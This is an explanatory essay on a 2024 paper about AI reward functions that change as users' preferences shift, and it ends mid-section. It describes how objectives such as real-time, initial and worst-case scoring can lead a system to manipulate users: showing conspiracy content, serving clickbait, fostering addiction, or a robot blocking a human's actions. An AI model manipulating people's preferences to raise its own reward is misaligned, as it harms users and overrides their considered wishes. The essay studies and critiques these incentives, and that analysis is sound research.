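# Choosing when an AI system's reward is evaluated, given that every option has known failures

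## What does it mean to choose when an AI system's reward is evaluated?

Designers train many AI systems, from video recommenders to chatbots, to score well on a measure of what people want. People's preferences change, and a system someone uses every day can be one of the causes, but the measure usually assumes they stay the same. A designer therefore has to decide which of a person's preferences the score should reflect: those at the start, at each moment, at the end, or those the person would have had if the system had done nothing.

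*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. In a harder version of the case, the designer has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than continually encouraging her to eat well. The assistant that scores best then talks her out of her worries and supports her bad diet. Alice ends up sincerely satisfied, but her earlier self might find the outcome horrifying.

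Choosing between the two Alices looks a bit like weighing the wishes of two different people, but it is harder because the assistant's behaviour helps determine who the later Alice will be.

Alice is not unusual. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect decades of research on how preferences change. Hunger changes how impatient people are, and people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. The wording of a question also affects preferences. People view a medical treatment more favorably when the question mentions survival rates than when it mentions the equivalent death rates. Kanwal and Tran criticize much of the work on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people want) for still treating preferences as stable and existing outside the system.

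### Reward, policy and horizon

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from experience which actions bring reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its usual parts: a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The model also has a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Carroll and colleagues omit it and add up reward over a fixed number of steps.

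A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. Since the world is partly a matter of chance, the same policy can turn out well or badly, so the quantity to maximise is an average over the ways things could go, the expected total reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

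Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action the system takes at that step, and $R$ the reward function. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. Which policy is optimal can depend heavily on the horizon. A recommender with a horizon of one step picks whatever the user is most likely to click on now. With a horizon of a hundred steps, it will pass up a click now if that leads to more clicks in total.

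When the goal is to do what a person wants, designers can't simply write $R$ down, so they learn it from feedback. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes the common method. A user compares two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm then fits a reward function that makes the user's choices likely. This produces a single $R$ that isn't tied to any particular time. If Alice made some of the comparisons in January and the rest in June, after changing her mind, the algorithm fits one function to all of them.

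### A model in which the reward function can change

Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to what they call a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP). It has five components, $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states of the world outside the person.
- $\Theta$ (theta) is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything about the person that affects how they evaluate the system's behaviour: preferences, beliefs, emotions and so on.
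- $A$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. Influence enters the model here, because the action can alter $\theta$.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is a family of reward functions, one for each $\theta$.

Each reward function $R_\theta$ in the family rates every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a cognitive state other than $\theta$. For example, Alice in January has a view about what the assistant should do in June, when she is craving a burger. The model represents both that view and the one she holds in June.

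Under the working definition, a person's current reward function $R_\theta$ is whatever the best available reward-learning method infers from them as they are now, and it changes when that result changes. Existing methods cannot cleanly separate preferences from moods, mistaken beliefs or biases, so all of these affect the result. Someone who wants no breakfast because they have just eaten one might appear to have a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change, but they let the answer depend on the method the designer uses.

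The paper gives reasons, which seem right, to doubt that one could avoid the problem by finding the person's single "true" reward function underneath the changes. That function may not exist. If it does, recovering it would require either a correct model of every bias in human feedback, which researchers have shown cannot be learned in general, or a person in an ideal state of knowledge and calm, which nobody reaches.

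The model also makes two simplifications. First, it treats the reward functions and their dynamics as known, although in practice a designer would have to estimate them. This strengthens the argument, because any difficulty that remains can't be due to missing data. Second, the reward functions rate actions and outcomes, but not the change from one cognitive state to another. This is a limitation, because a wish like "don't turn me into that sort of person" can be represented only indirectly, through low ratings for the actions that would cause the change.

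### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one state of the world, two cognitive states and two actions. At each step the system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them puts Bob in the influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his unaffected state. His ratings are as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
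|---|---|---|
| Unaffected Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies regardless of Bob's condition when the action happens. Unaffected Bob wants never to be shown conspiracy content, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants to be shown it, even if he later loses interest.

The best policy is never to show the content if we judge by the top row, and always to show it if we judge by the bottom row, so no policy is best by both. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is optimal for every reachable reward function. A reward function is reachable if at least one policy gives the person some chance of ending up with it. An ordinary MDP has only one reward function, so it cannot be ambiguous in this sense.

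The paper presents these numbers as what a reward-learning method might plausibly return, and acknowledges that the ambiguity depends on them. A critic could say that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad for Bob, then unaffected Bob's −100 is too mild and should grow with the number of steps at stake. But influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers in response, and the two would keep raising their numbers forever. Adding their ratings at all assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute.

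### Influence, relative to doing nothing

Bob's preferences might have changed anyway. To say that a system influenced him, one needs an account of what would have happened without it, and the DR-MDP supplies this through the inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system takes a do-nothing action at every step. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through. A policy $\pi$ influences the person's reward function if

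$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

that is, if it changes the probabilities of those sequences compared with inaction. When every policy that is optimal under some objective does this, the objective creates an influence incentive.

These definitions are deliberately broad. They include both a tutor who gets a pupil interested in algebra and a feed that radicalises Bob, without distinguishing welcome influence from unwelcome influence. They also include accidental influence. For example, if an objective rewards a system only for behaving as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happens to shift people's preferences, the system has an influence incentive under the definition, even though its score doesn't depend on those preferences.

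The main weakness is the baseline, because inaction is much harder to define for a social media feed, which has to show something, than for an assistant that can stay silent. Researchers who measure how feeds amplify content have compared them with posts in reverse chronological order, with random recommendations and with no platform at all. Each comparison gives a different estimate of the feed's influence. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice and keep it as a theoretical tool.

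### Seven objectives

In a normatively ambiguous case the designer has to pick a rule, $U(\xi)$, that scores a whole history $\xi$ of states, cognitive states and actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either invites unwanted influence or leaves the system doing too little. Seven of them differ in which reward functions score which steps, or in which policies and how many steps they consider. (The eighth, ParetoUD, accepts only policies that every reachable reward function rates at least as high as inaction.)

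In the formulas below, $r_t(\theta)$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the score that the person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to step $t$. Real-time reward scores each step by the reward function the person has at that step:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0(\theta_0) + r_1(\theta_1) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta_{H-1}) \,\big]$$

The idea behind it is that whoever is living through a moment should judge it. Suppose Bob starts out unaffected and the horizon is three steps. If the system does nothing, he gives a reward of 10 at each step, for a total of 30. If it shows him conspiracy content throughout, he gives −100 at the first step, before the content has changed him, and then 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100. Influencing him earns less than doing nothing over one step (−100 versus 10) or two (0 versus 20), but more from three steps on, and the lead grows by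 90 with each further step. If Bob's initial objection were ten times as strong, at −1,000, influencing him would still earn more from thirteen steps on.

Initial reward uses the starting cognitive state $\theta_0$ at every step:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0(\theta_0) + r_1(\theta_0) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta_0) \,\big]$$

Its appeal is that the system seems to gain nothing by changing the person, since the score ignores any change (the appearance turns out to be misleading). Final reward uses $\theta_H$, the cognitive state after the last action:

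$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0(\theta_H) + r_1(\theta_H) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta_H) \,\big]$$

This fits the idea that people judge best in hindsight. In Bob's case, it favours influencing him even at a horizon of one step, because the system has already changed him by the time he judges.

Natural-shifts reward asks how the person would have evaluated each step had the system done nothing up to then:

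$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_t(\theta)\right]$$

The inner sum is a weighted average. If Alice, left alone, would have had a 70% chance of still caring about her diet at step 50 and a 30% chance of having stopped, then the health-conscious reward function gets 70% of the weight in that step's score and the other gets 30%, regardless of her actual state at step 50.

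Constrained real-time reward keeps the real-time formula but rules out any policy that influences the person:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0(\theta_0) + r_1(\theta_1) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta_{H-1}) \,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Myopic reward instead cuts the horizon to a single step. At each $t$ the system maximises $\mathbb{E}[r_t(\theta_t)]$ and ignores everything after it. Privileged reward drops timing altogether. The designer names one cognitive state $\theta^*$ as the right judge and scores every step by it:

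$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0(\theta^*) + r_1(\theta^*) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta^*) \,\big]$$

The next table works out Bob's case under all seven, with three steps and Bob unaffected at the start.

| Objective | Always do nothing | Always show the content | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 30 | 100 | Show |
| Initial | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Final | 30 | 300 | Show |
| Natural-shifts | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
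| Constrained real-time | 30 | Ruled out | Do nothing |
| Myopic (first step only) | 10 | −100 | Do nothing |
| Privileged, unaffected Bob as judge | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Privileged, influenced Bob as judge | −300 | 300 | Show |

The table makes initial reward look safer than it is. If the system had first met Bob when he was already a conspiracy theorist, the initial-reward row would show −300 and 300, and the best policy would be to keep him that way.

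### Which objectives existing training resembles

Designers usually choose from this list by accident, through the way they collect feedback. Carroll and colleagues try to work out which objective each common method comes closest to.

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning over many steps are similar to systems that optimize real-time reward. They count clicks or other engagement as reward, and each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Most recommenders in use when the paper came out looked only at the next recommendation, so they were closer to myopic reward. But such a system can still drift towards the policy that a long horizon would have produced if a company repeatedly retrains it to pick whatever predicts the longest viewing session.

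In two-phase reward modelling, the designer learns a reward function and then trains a system to maximise it. On one reading, this resembles initial reward, because the first phase records a person's preferences at one time and the second treats them as permanent. For example, a therapy chatbot might learn a client's preferences in the first week and then plan months of conversation around them.

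Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made chatbots pleasant to talk to, is harder to classify because the classification depends on what counts as a step. In the standard version, people compare finished responses. If a step is one token (a word or a piece of one), this resembles final reward, because the rater judges the whole sequence afterwards, in whatever frame of mind reading it has left them. If a step is a whole turn of conversation, it resembles myopic reward, because the training considers only the next response. Small design changes can also change the classification. Having the user rate every turn and training on the sum of those ratings over the conversation would come close to real-time reward, while using a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of the conversation would come close to final reward.

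The remaining objectives appear mostly in research. Two proposals from 2022, one of them for recommender systems, were forerunners of natural-shifts reward. Constrained real-time reward is the paper's own suggestion. Privileged reward covers attempts to remove known biases from people's feedback. It also covers Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" from 2004, the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

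Carroll and colleagues rightly call these matches approximate. The argument depends on three assumptions: the system's information is rich enough to reveal the cognitive state of the person giving feedback, different people's preferences change in the same ways, and training covers the situations the system will meet later. Chatbot training fits the first assumption poorly, since the raters are often paid annotators rather than the people who will use the product. Any incentive to persuade then applies first to the annotators. Where the assumptions fail, the learned reward function mixes the judgements of many people in many moods, and the nearest objective is privileged reward with a $\theta^*$ that may belong to nobody. The matches can therefore help a designer ask whose judgement feeds into a system, but not predict what that system will do.

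### Why adding the cognitive state to the model does not settle the question

Bob's cognitive state can be treated as part of the state of the world. The state then becomes the pair $(s_t, \theta_t)$, and a single reward function covers every pair. This seems to remove the ambiguity, so someone used to ordinary MDPs may feel that the extra formalism is unnecessary.

With the enlarged state, the designer still has to choose when reward is evaluated in order to fill in the numbers. When the system shows conspiracy content to unaffected Bob and he becomes influenced, the single reward function needs one number for that step, but Bob would say −100 just before it and 100 just after. Entering −100 looks natural, but using Bob's evaluation from just before each step gives exactly the real-time objective, so the designer has chosen real-time reward without noticing. Entering 100 uses the later Bob's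 evaluation instead. If the designer enters nothing until someone has argued for one of the numbers, the question is still open. Enlarging the state also loses useful information, because a single number per step can't also record what unaffected Bob thinks about steps that happen while he is influenced.

A theorem in the same paper shows that for any rule $U(\xi)$ that scores whole histories, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. The state of this MDP records everything that has happened so far, and the reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is $U(\xi)$. The construction works equally well for initial, final and real-time reward, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

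Carroll and colleagues use an example to show that no formula can find the right answer from the structure of the problem alone. Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. A nudge makes her energised, and energised Diana gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, even for times when she is tired. Bob's case has the same numbers and transitions. Yet many people who would side with unaffected Bob would side with energised Diana, or would at least hesitate, since nudging someone who has asked for peace is paternalistic. Any $U(\xi)$ that depends only on the numbers and transitions must treat the two cases alike, so if it makes the nudge optimal, it makes the conspiracy theories optimal too. A designer who knew in advance that the system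 would meet only Bob, or only Diana, could pick an objective to suit, but a social media feed will meet both.

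## Where does each timing of evaluation fail?

A feed that serves both Bob and Diana needs an objective that does tolerably well in many kinds of cases. Carroll and colleagues tested the candidate objectives by working out the best policy under each in five small cases, including Bob's and Diana's.

In the third case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

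In the fourth case, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait gets higher ratings from users who still trust the feed, but it leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations, and their later ratings drop. Showing ordinary news counts as doing nothing, because a feed ranked by upvotes would show it by default.

In the fifth, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can leave him alone, or it can raise his target to three or four units by making him anxious about dehydration.

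The table shows which action each objective selects in each case's starting state: Bob is unaffected, Derek is ambitious, the user is trusting, Diana is tired, and Charlie is aiming for two units. The marks are Carroll and colleagues' verdicts: ✓ for desirable, ~✓ for desirable with some reservation, ✗ for undesirable, and ? for hard to assess.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana | Charlie |
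|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracies ✗ | Nothing ✓ | News, with clickbait at the last step ✓ | Nudge ? | Nothing ~✓ |
| Final | Show conspiracies ✗ | Encourage until the last step ✗ | News ✓ | Nudge ? | Nothing ~✓ |
| Initial | Nothing ✓ | Encourage ✗ | Clickbait ✗ | Nothing ~✓ | Raise target to 3 ? |
| Natural-shifts | Nothing ✓ | Encourage ✗ | Clickbait ✗ | Nothing ~✓ | Raise target to 3 ? |
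| Constrained real-time | Nothing ✓ | Nothing ✓ | News ✓ | Nothing ~✓ | Nothing ~✓ |
| Myopic | Nothing ✓ | Encourage ✗ | Clickbait ✗ | Nothing ~✓ | Raise target to 4 ✗ |
| Privileged, changed self as judge | Show conspiracies ✗ | Nothing ✓ | News ✓ | Nudge ? | Raise target to 4 ? |

Privileged reward with the starting self as judge gives the same results as initial reward, so it has no row of its own.

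Carroll and colleagues warn that the marks are their own judgement and that readers may object. The ✗ for encouraging Derek is probably the easiest to dispute, because he wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, and plenty of people admire those who make that choice. Charlie's ✗ under myopic reward is also less significant than it seems. His ratings depend on how much he is drinking now, so all three actions score the same over a single step, and the paper lists the worst-looking policy when several tie.

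Ranking the objectives by counting crosses would be a mistake. Real-time reward has only one and myopic reward has three, but Carroll and colleagues expect real-time reward to often lead to highly undesirable influence. They built the cases to prove that each objective can fail, which takes only one case per objective. The table doesn't show how often a real recommender or chatbot would encounter a case like Bob's or Derek's.

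The initial and natural-shifts rows are identical, which is also a result of the choice of cases. None of the five people would change if the system did nothing, so the reward functions they would have had without it are the ones they started with. The two objectives can differ only when someone would have changed without the system.

### Real-time reward can go against everyone's wishes

In Bob's case, real-time reward at least sides with somebody, since influenced Bob wants the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which it sides with nobody. The person's state changes in the same way as Bob's, but the ratings are different:

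| | System does nothing | System influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting self | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced self | 25 | 20 |

Both selves rate doing nothing 5 points higher, so they agree on what the system should do. But the influenced self rates everything higher than the other self does, so real-time reward favours keeping the person in that state.

Over three steps, a system that does nothing collects 5 points each time, for a total of 15. If it influences the person twice and then does nothing, it collects 0 from the starting self and then 20 and 25 from the influenced self, for a total of 45, the highest score available. Yet both selves would score inaction higher than this policy. The starting self would give inaction 15 points in total and the policy 5, and the influenced self would give inaction 75 and the policy 65.

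A higher real-time score may mean that the influenced person has become happier, or only that they now rate more generously. A system that turns three-star reviewers into five-star reviewers raises its score even if nobody's life has improved. Even if the person is happier, Carroll and colleagues reject the claim that the system did them a favour, arguing that when all of a person's selves agree, the system should respect their decision.

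### Initial reward can prevent change or cause it

Scoring everything by the starting self removes that incentive, because a more generous later self's scores don't count. It fails when the starting self is a poor judge. Suppose Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when he starts using the system, then loses interest for some unrelated reason. He now objects to the content, but under initial reward the system should still show it to him, which makes him a conspiracy theorist again.

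In Bob's case this lock-in is a side effect. His starting self gives 100 points for each showing whether or not he currently believes the theories, so the system gains nothing from his return. In another example from the same paper, based on the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*, the system gains directly by preventing change.

A human and a robot make soup together. The human cares about the score and about which job they do. Each finished dish is worth 25 points. The human's job preference is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. They get $\theta$ extra points for each onion they put in a pot and $1 - \theta$ for each plate they deliver. Doing a job makes them like it more, so each onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

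Suppose the human starts at $\theta = 0$, caring only about plates. They find nothing useful in a far corner of the kitchen and head back. On the way, they could easily drop an onion into a pot, which would help the score. But this would move $\theta$ to ½, making them want to spend more time on onions and less on plates. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore has a reason to block them from doing this.

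The kitchen explains why it is wrong to think that a system has no reason to influence preferences if its score ignores changes in them. People act on their preferences, and what they do affects the outcomes that the starting self is judging. (Real-time reward goes wrong in the same kitchen in the opposite direction. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves onions can collect more points, and the robot has a reason to block the plates until the human gives in and starts on the onions.)

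Derek's case goes further, because satisfying his starting self requires changing him. Ambitious Derek rates the poet's life highly, so initial reward favours encouraging him to take it up. Once he is living it, he rates it at −10 per step. Under initial reward, the system should still encourage him, because the unhappy poet's ratings don't count towards the score. The best policy would be the same even if he rated that life at −1,000, which is why Carroll and colleagues say that initial reward can be arbitrarily bad when judged by real-time reward.

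Natural-shifts reward does no better here, because without the system Derek would still have been an ambitious man who wrote no poetry. He would have kept approving of the poet's life because he had never tried it. In this case the system's influence gives Derek relevant experience, but the objective excludes that experience from the evaluation.

Charlie's case is similar, with smaller numbers. At the start he drinks one unit, wants two and rates the situation at −1. Raising his target to three gets him to drink two, which his starting self rates at 0, so the change is an improvement by initial reward. But Charlie now wants three units and worries about dehydration, and he rates his new situation at −5. He is one unit short of his target both before and after, so the 4-point drop in his own rating comes from the worry.

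Under final reward, the best policy encourages Derek at every step except the last. If he were still an unhappy poet at the final evaluation, he would condemn the whole history. Doing nothing at the last step lets his old ambition return, so the policy secures a favorable judgment from Derek on a life that he disliked while he was living it.

### Ruling out influence leaves little to do

Constrained real-time reward avoids all of these failures, so it has no crosses in the table. But it also selects inaction in every column, including the clickbait case, where inaction means showing ordinary news. Carroll and colleagues count this as a different kind of failure. An educational assistant or a therapy chatbot is useful largely because it changes people, which this constraint would prevent.

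The table makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because in its cases nearly everything the system could do changes the person. An assistant that books train tickets can do plenty without changing its user's preferences. The definition of influence is strict, though, so even a booking that slightly improves someone's mood breaks the constraint if that mood affects how they rate the system. A designer could allow small deviations, but would then have to decide how small, and whether a large welcome change is worse than a small unwelcome one.

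### Why changing the horizon doesn't fix the objectives

A designer might instead keep one of the simpler objectives and change how far ahead the system plans. Researchers had disagreed about whether a shorter or longer horizon was safer. Some wanted systems to consider only the next step, but others had found influence incentives even at a single step, and work at YouTube suggested that a longer horizon could remove some of them. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by showing that the horizon affects influence in several ways at once.

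A short horizon prevents a system from learning some kinds of influence. If changing someone's mind about a subject takes fifty steps, a system trained with a ten-step horizon can't complete the plan, so it can't learn that the plan leads to reward. This rules out good influence as well as bad, because teaching someone a difficult concept also takes many steps.

Influence that is within reach may still cost more than it earns. Bob's first exposure to conspiracy content loses points, and real-time reward needs three steps to recover them. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1, for cases that meet these conditions:

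- The person has two possible cognitive states, $\theta_0$ at the start and $\theta_\Delta$ after influence.
- The change happens only if the system takes a particular action in a state of the world that it can reach, and it can't be undone.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance.

Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the very long run, starting from state of the world $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s_0$ be the starting state of the world, and $s'_\Delta$ the state just after the influence. The theorem says that if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

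$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) - \max_{\pi'} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

for a positive number $\epsilon$, where $\pi'$ ranges over the policies that never influence the person, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

In the proof, reaching the point of influence takes a fixed number of steps and loses the system a fixed number of points, however long the horizon is. From then on, the system earns at least $\epsilon$ more per step on average than it could have earned otherwise, so over a long enough horizon the total gain exceeds the initial loss.

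Bob's case doesn't meet the conditions, since doing nothing returns him to his unaffected state, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose influenced Bob gave conspiracy content only 11 points, while unaffected Bob gives 10 for being left alone. Showing it at every step would then earn more than doing nothing if the horizon were longer than 111 steps. A keen user of a video app might scroll through that many items in an evening.

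The theorem gives a sufficient condition and doesn't address whether the influence is good. It shows that people can't rely on a strong initial objection to protect them, because a small lasting advantage outweighs any fixed objection if the system looks far enough ahead.

Short horizons can also fail, as when clickbait disillusions users. To use made-up numbers, suppose a trusting user gives 10 points to ordinary news and 15 to clickbait, while a disillusioned user gives 3 to news and nothing to clickbait. Over one step, clickbait wins by 15 to 10. Over two steps, opening with clickbait earns at most 18, whereas opening with news and ending with clickbait earns 25. A system that maximises reward over two steps therefore shows news first, while one that maximises it over a single step shows clickbait to every user who still trusts it.

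YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and according to Carroll and colleagues, its test supported the idea that clickbait harms engagement in the long term. But they also describe a hypothetical recommender that stops showing clickbait after its designer lengthens the horizon, then learns how to make its users addicted. The shorter horizon had prevented this because addiction takes time to build.

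Nor is there always a single point at which influence begins to pay. In another constructed case, the unaffected person gives 1 point per step for inaction and −10 for influence. Influence takes two steps to work. The influenced person then gives 9 points for more of it, then 8, then 7, and so on down. Comparing the totals gives:

| Horizon (steps) | Result under real-time reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | The system can't change the person |
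| 2 to 5 | It can, but inaction scores higher |
| 6 to 15 | Influence scores higher |
| 16 or more | Inaction scores higher again |

Over six steps, influence totals 10 and inaction 6, but over sixteen, influence totals 15 and inaction 16. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case where influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one. They consider this alternation very unlikely in practice, which seems right. Still, to pick a safe horizon, a designer has to know how quickly each kind of influence works and when its drawbacks appear, and a feed can exert many kinds of influence with different timings.

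### Does the model leave out the information that matters?

The Bob and Diana cases are mathematically identical, so every row of the table has the same decision for both, and only the verdicts differ. If it is right to side with unaffected Bob and with energised Diana, every objective in the table leads to the wrong decision in at least one of the two cases.

Carroll and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that nudging Diana is right, but their own assessments don't support this. They call nudging her hard to assess and leaving her alone roughly desirable, so a system that does nothing passes in both cases. The argument therefore works only for someone who thinks the nudge is right. A different example with the same numbers would make a stronger case. Suppose a patient recovering from knee surgery hates being reminded of his exercises while he is stiff. Once he has warmed up, he wants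 the reminders to continue, including on stiff mornings, and without them he slides back. Many people would say that the system should remind him.

The natural reply is that the model omits facts that distinguish the cases, such as that conspiracy theories are false, that exercise is healthy, and that Diana may have told the trainer at sign-up to push her. If the designer records such facts in the state, or the people involved express them in their ratings, the cases are no longer identical and a formula can treat them differently.

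Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on this kind of omission, but argue that designers won't be able to repair it in practice. It is very hard to get people to express everything morally relevant, particularly as numbers, and only correct reward functions would guarantee that the differences show up. Even correct reward functions might not be enough, because if there is no common scale for comparing the ratings of different people, or of one person's different selves, Bob's true numbers could still match Diana's.

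The reward-learning paper *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) gives another reason to expect omissions. It points out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else, and that people's beliefs about how to reach their goals distort the result. Tired Diana's −100 for a nudge could mean that she values an evening of peace. It could equally mean that she wants to be fit but wrongly believes a workout tonight would do her no good. The first is a good reason to leave her alone and the second is a much weaker one, but the designer can't tell which applies from a method that learns only the −100.

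The reply still succeeds against the strongest version of the claim. Nobody has shown that every possible rule must fail, only that a rule must fail if it is based only on ratings and transitions, as all seven objectives in the table are. A rule could also depend on whether the system's statements are true, or whether the person asked for the influence beforehand. Someone would then have to decide which of these facts count and how much, which is the kind of moral decision the formula was supposed to make unnecessary. Even including Diana's instruction at sign-up, which looks easy, requires such a decision. Alice gave her assistant the same sort of instruction about fast food, and a designer who always enforces such instructions has sided with the earlier self.

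## Can a system be scored by its worst result across several candidate reward functions?

A designer who doesn't want to side with one self can keep several as candidates and look for behaviour that none of them rates too badly. For Alice, the candidates might be the self who wants to eat better and the self who wants fast food. The designer then needs a rule for turning their scores into one decision. Under a cautious rule, the designer judges each behaviour by its result for the candidate it serves worst.

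Suppose Alice's assistant can order a burger, order soup or order nothing, and her two selves give these made-up scores:

| | Health-conscious Alice | Hungry Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| Soup | 4 | 5 |
| Burger | 2 | 9 |

Maximin picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 1 for nothing, 4 for soup and 2 for the burger, so it picks soup. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest shortfall from any candidate's best option is smallest. Soup scores 4 points below the burger for hungry Alice, while the burger scores only 2 points below soup for health-conscious Alice, so this rule picks the burger. Maximin gain over inaction picks the option whose smallest gain over doing nothing is largest. For health-conscious Alice, the burger scores a point below no order at all, whereas soup scores above no order for both versions of Alice, so this rule picks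 soup.

The same rules apply to policies that run over many steps. Let $C$ be the list of candidates, and let

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta)\right]$$

be the total score that candidate $\theta$ gives to policy $\pi$ on average. Maximin solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\theta \in C}\ EU_\theta(\pi)$$

Minimax regret solves

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\theta \in C}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'} EU_\theta(\pi') - EU_\theta(\pi)\Big]$$

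and maximin gain over inaction solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\theta \in C}\ \Big[EU_\theta(\pi) - EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\Big]$$

### Four answers for Bob

The rules' results can differ much more than they do for Alice's dinner. The calculation below uses Bob's ratings from Carroll and colleagues but doesn't appear in their paper.

Suppose the system has ten steps and shows Bob conspiracy content in a share $p$ of them. Each Bob rates an action the same way whatever state he is in when it happens, so the totals depend only on $p$:

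- Unaffected Bob gives $10 \times [10(1-p) - 100p] = 100 - 1100p$.
- Influenced Bob gives $10 \times [-100(1-p) + 100p] = -1000 + 2000p$.

More content lowers the first total and raises the second, so the best share under maximin is the one that makes the totals equal, $p = 11/31$.

For minimax regret, unaffected Bob's best possible total is 100 and influenced Bob's is 1,000. Their regrets are $1100p$ and $2000(1-p)$, which are equal at $p = 20/31$.

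A designer might worry that the two Bobs use different scales, and stretch or shrink each one's totals so that his worst possible total becomes 0 and his best becomes 1. The rescaled totals are $1-p$ and $p$, so maximin now selects one half. (Minimax regret does too, because each regret is now just 1 minus the score.)

The gains over inaction are $-1100p$ and $2000p$. Any content at all makes the lower one negative, so the best share is zero.

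| Rule | Share of steps with conspiracy content | Unaffected Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 11/31 (35%) | −290 | −290 |
| Minimax regret | 20/31 (65%) | −610 | 290 |
| Maximin after rescaling to 0–1 | 1/2 (50%) | −450 | 0 |
| Maximin gain over inaction | 0 | 100 | −1,000 |

Ten steps can't be divided into 31 equal parts, so a system would have to randomize to reach some of these shares. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) treats a minimax-regret policy as a random mix of policies, each of which is optimal for some candidate. For Bob, this could mean a single random draw at the start that gives him conspiracy theories at every step with probability 20/31, and otherwise at none. The average totals are the same as if the system had spread the content out, so the rule scores both approaches equally.

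Three of the four rules have the system show conspiracy theories to Bob, who starts out not wanting them. If it did nothing, influenced Bob would never exist. But his reward function is still one of the candidates, and its −1,000 gives inaction the lowest maximin score of any policy. Showing the content about a third of the time raises the score to −290. This counts as manipulation here because it changes Bob's preferences, it raises the system's score, and Bob has good reason to reject it. In this case, worst-case scoring requires the system to manipulate him.

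The shares also change easily. The next table repeats the calculation with one change at a time.

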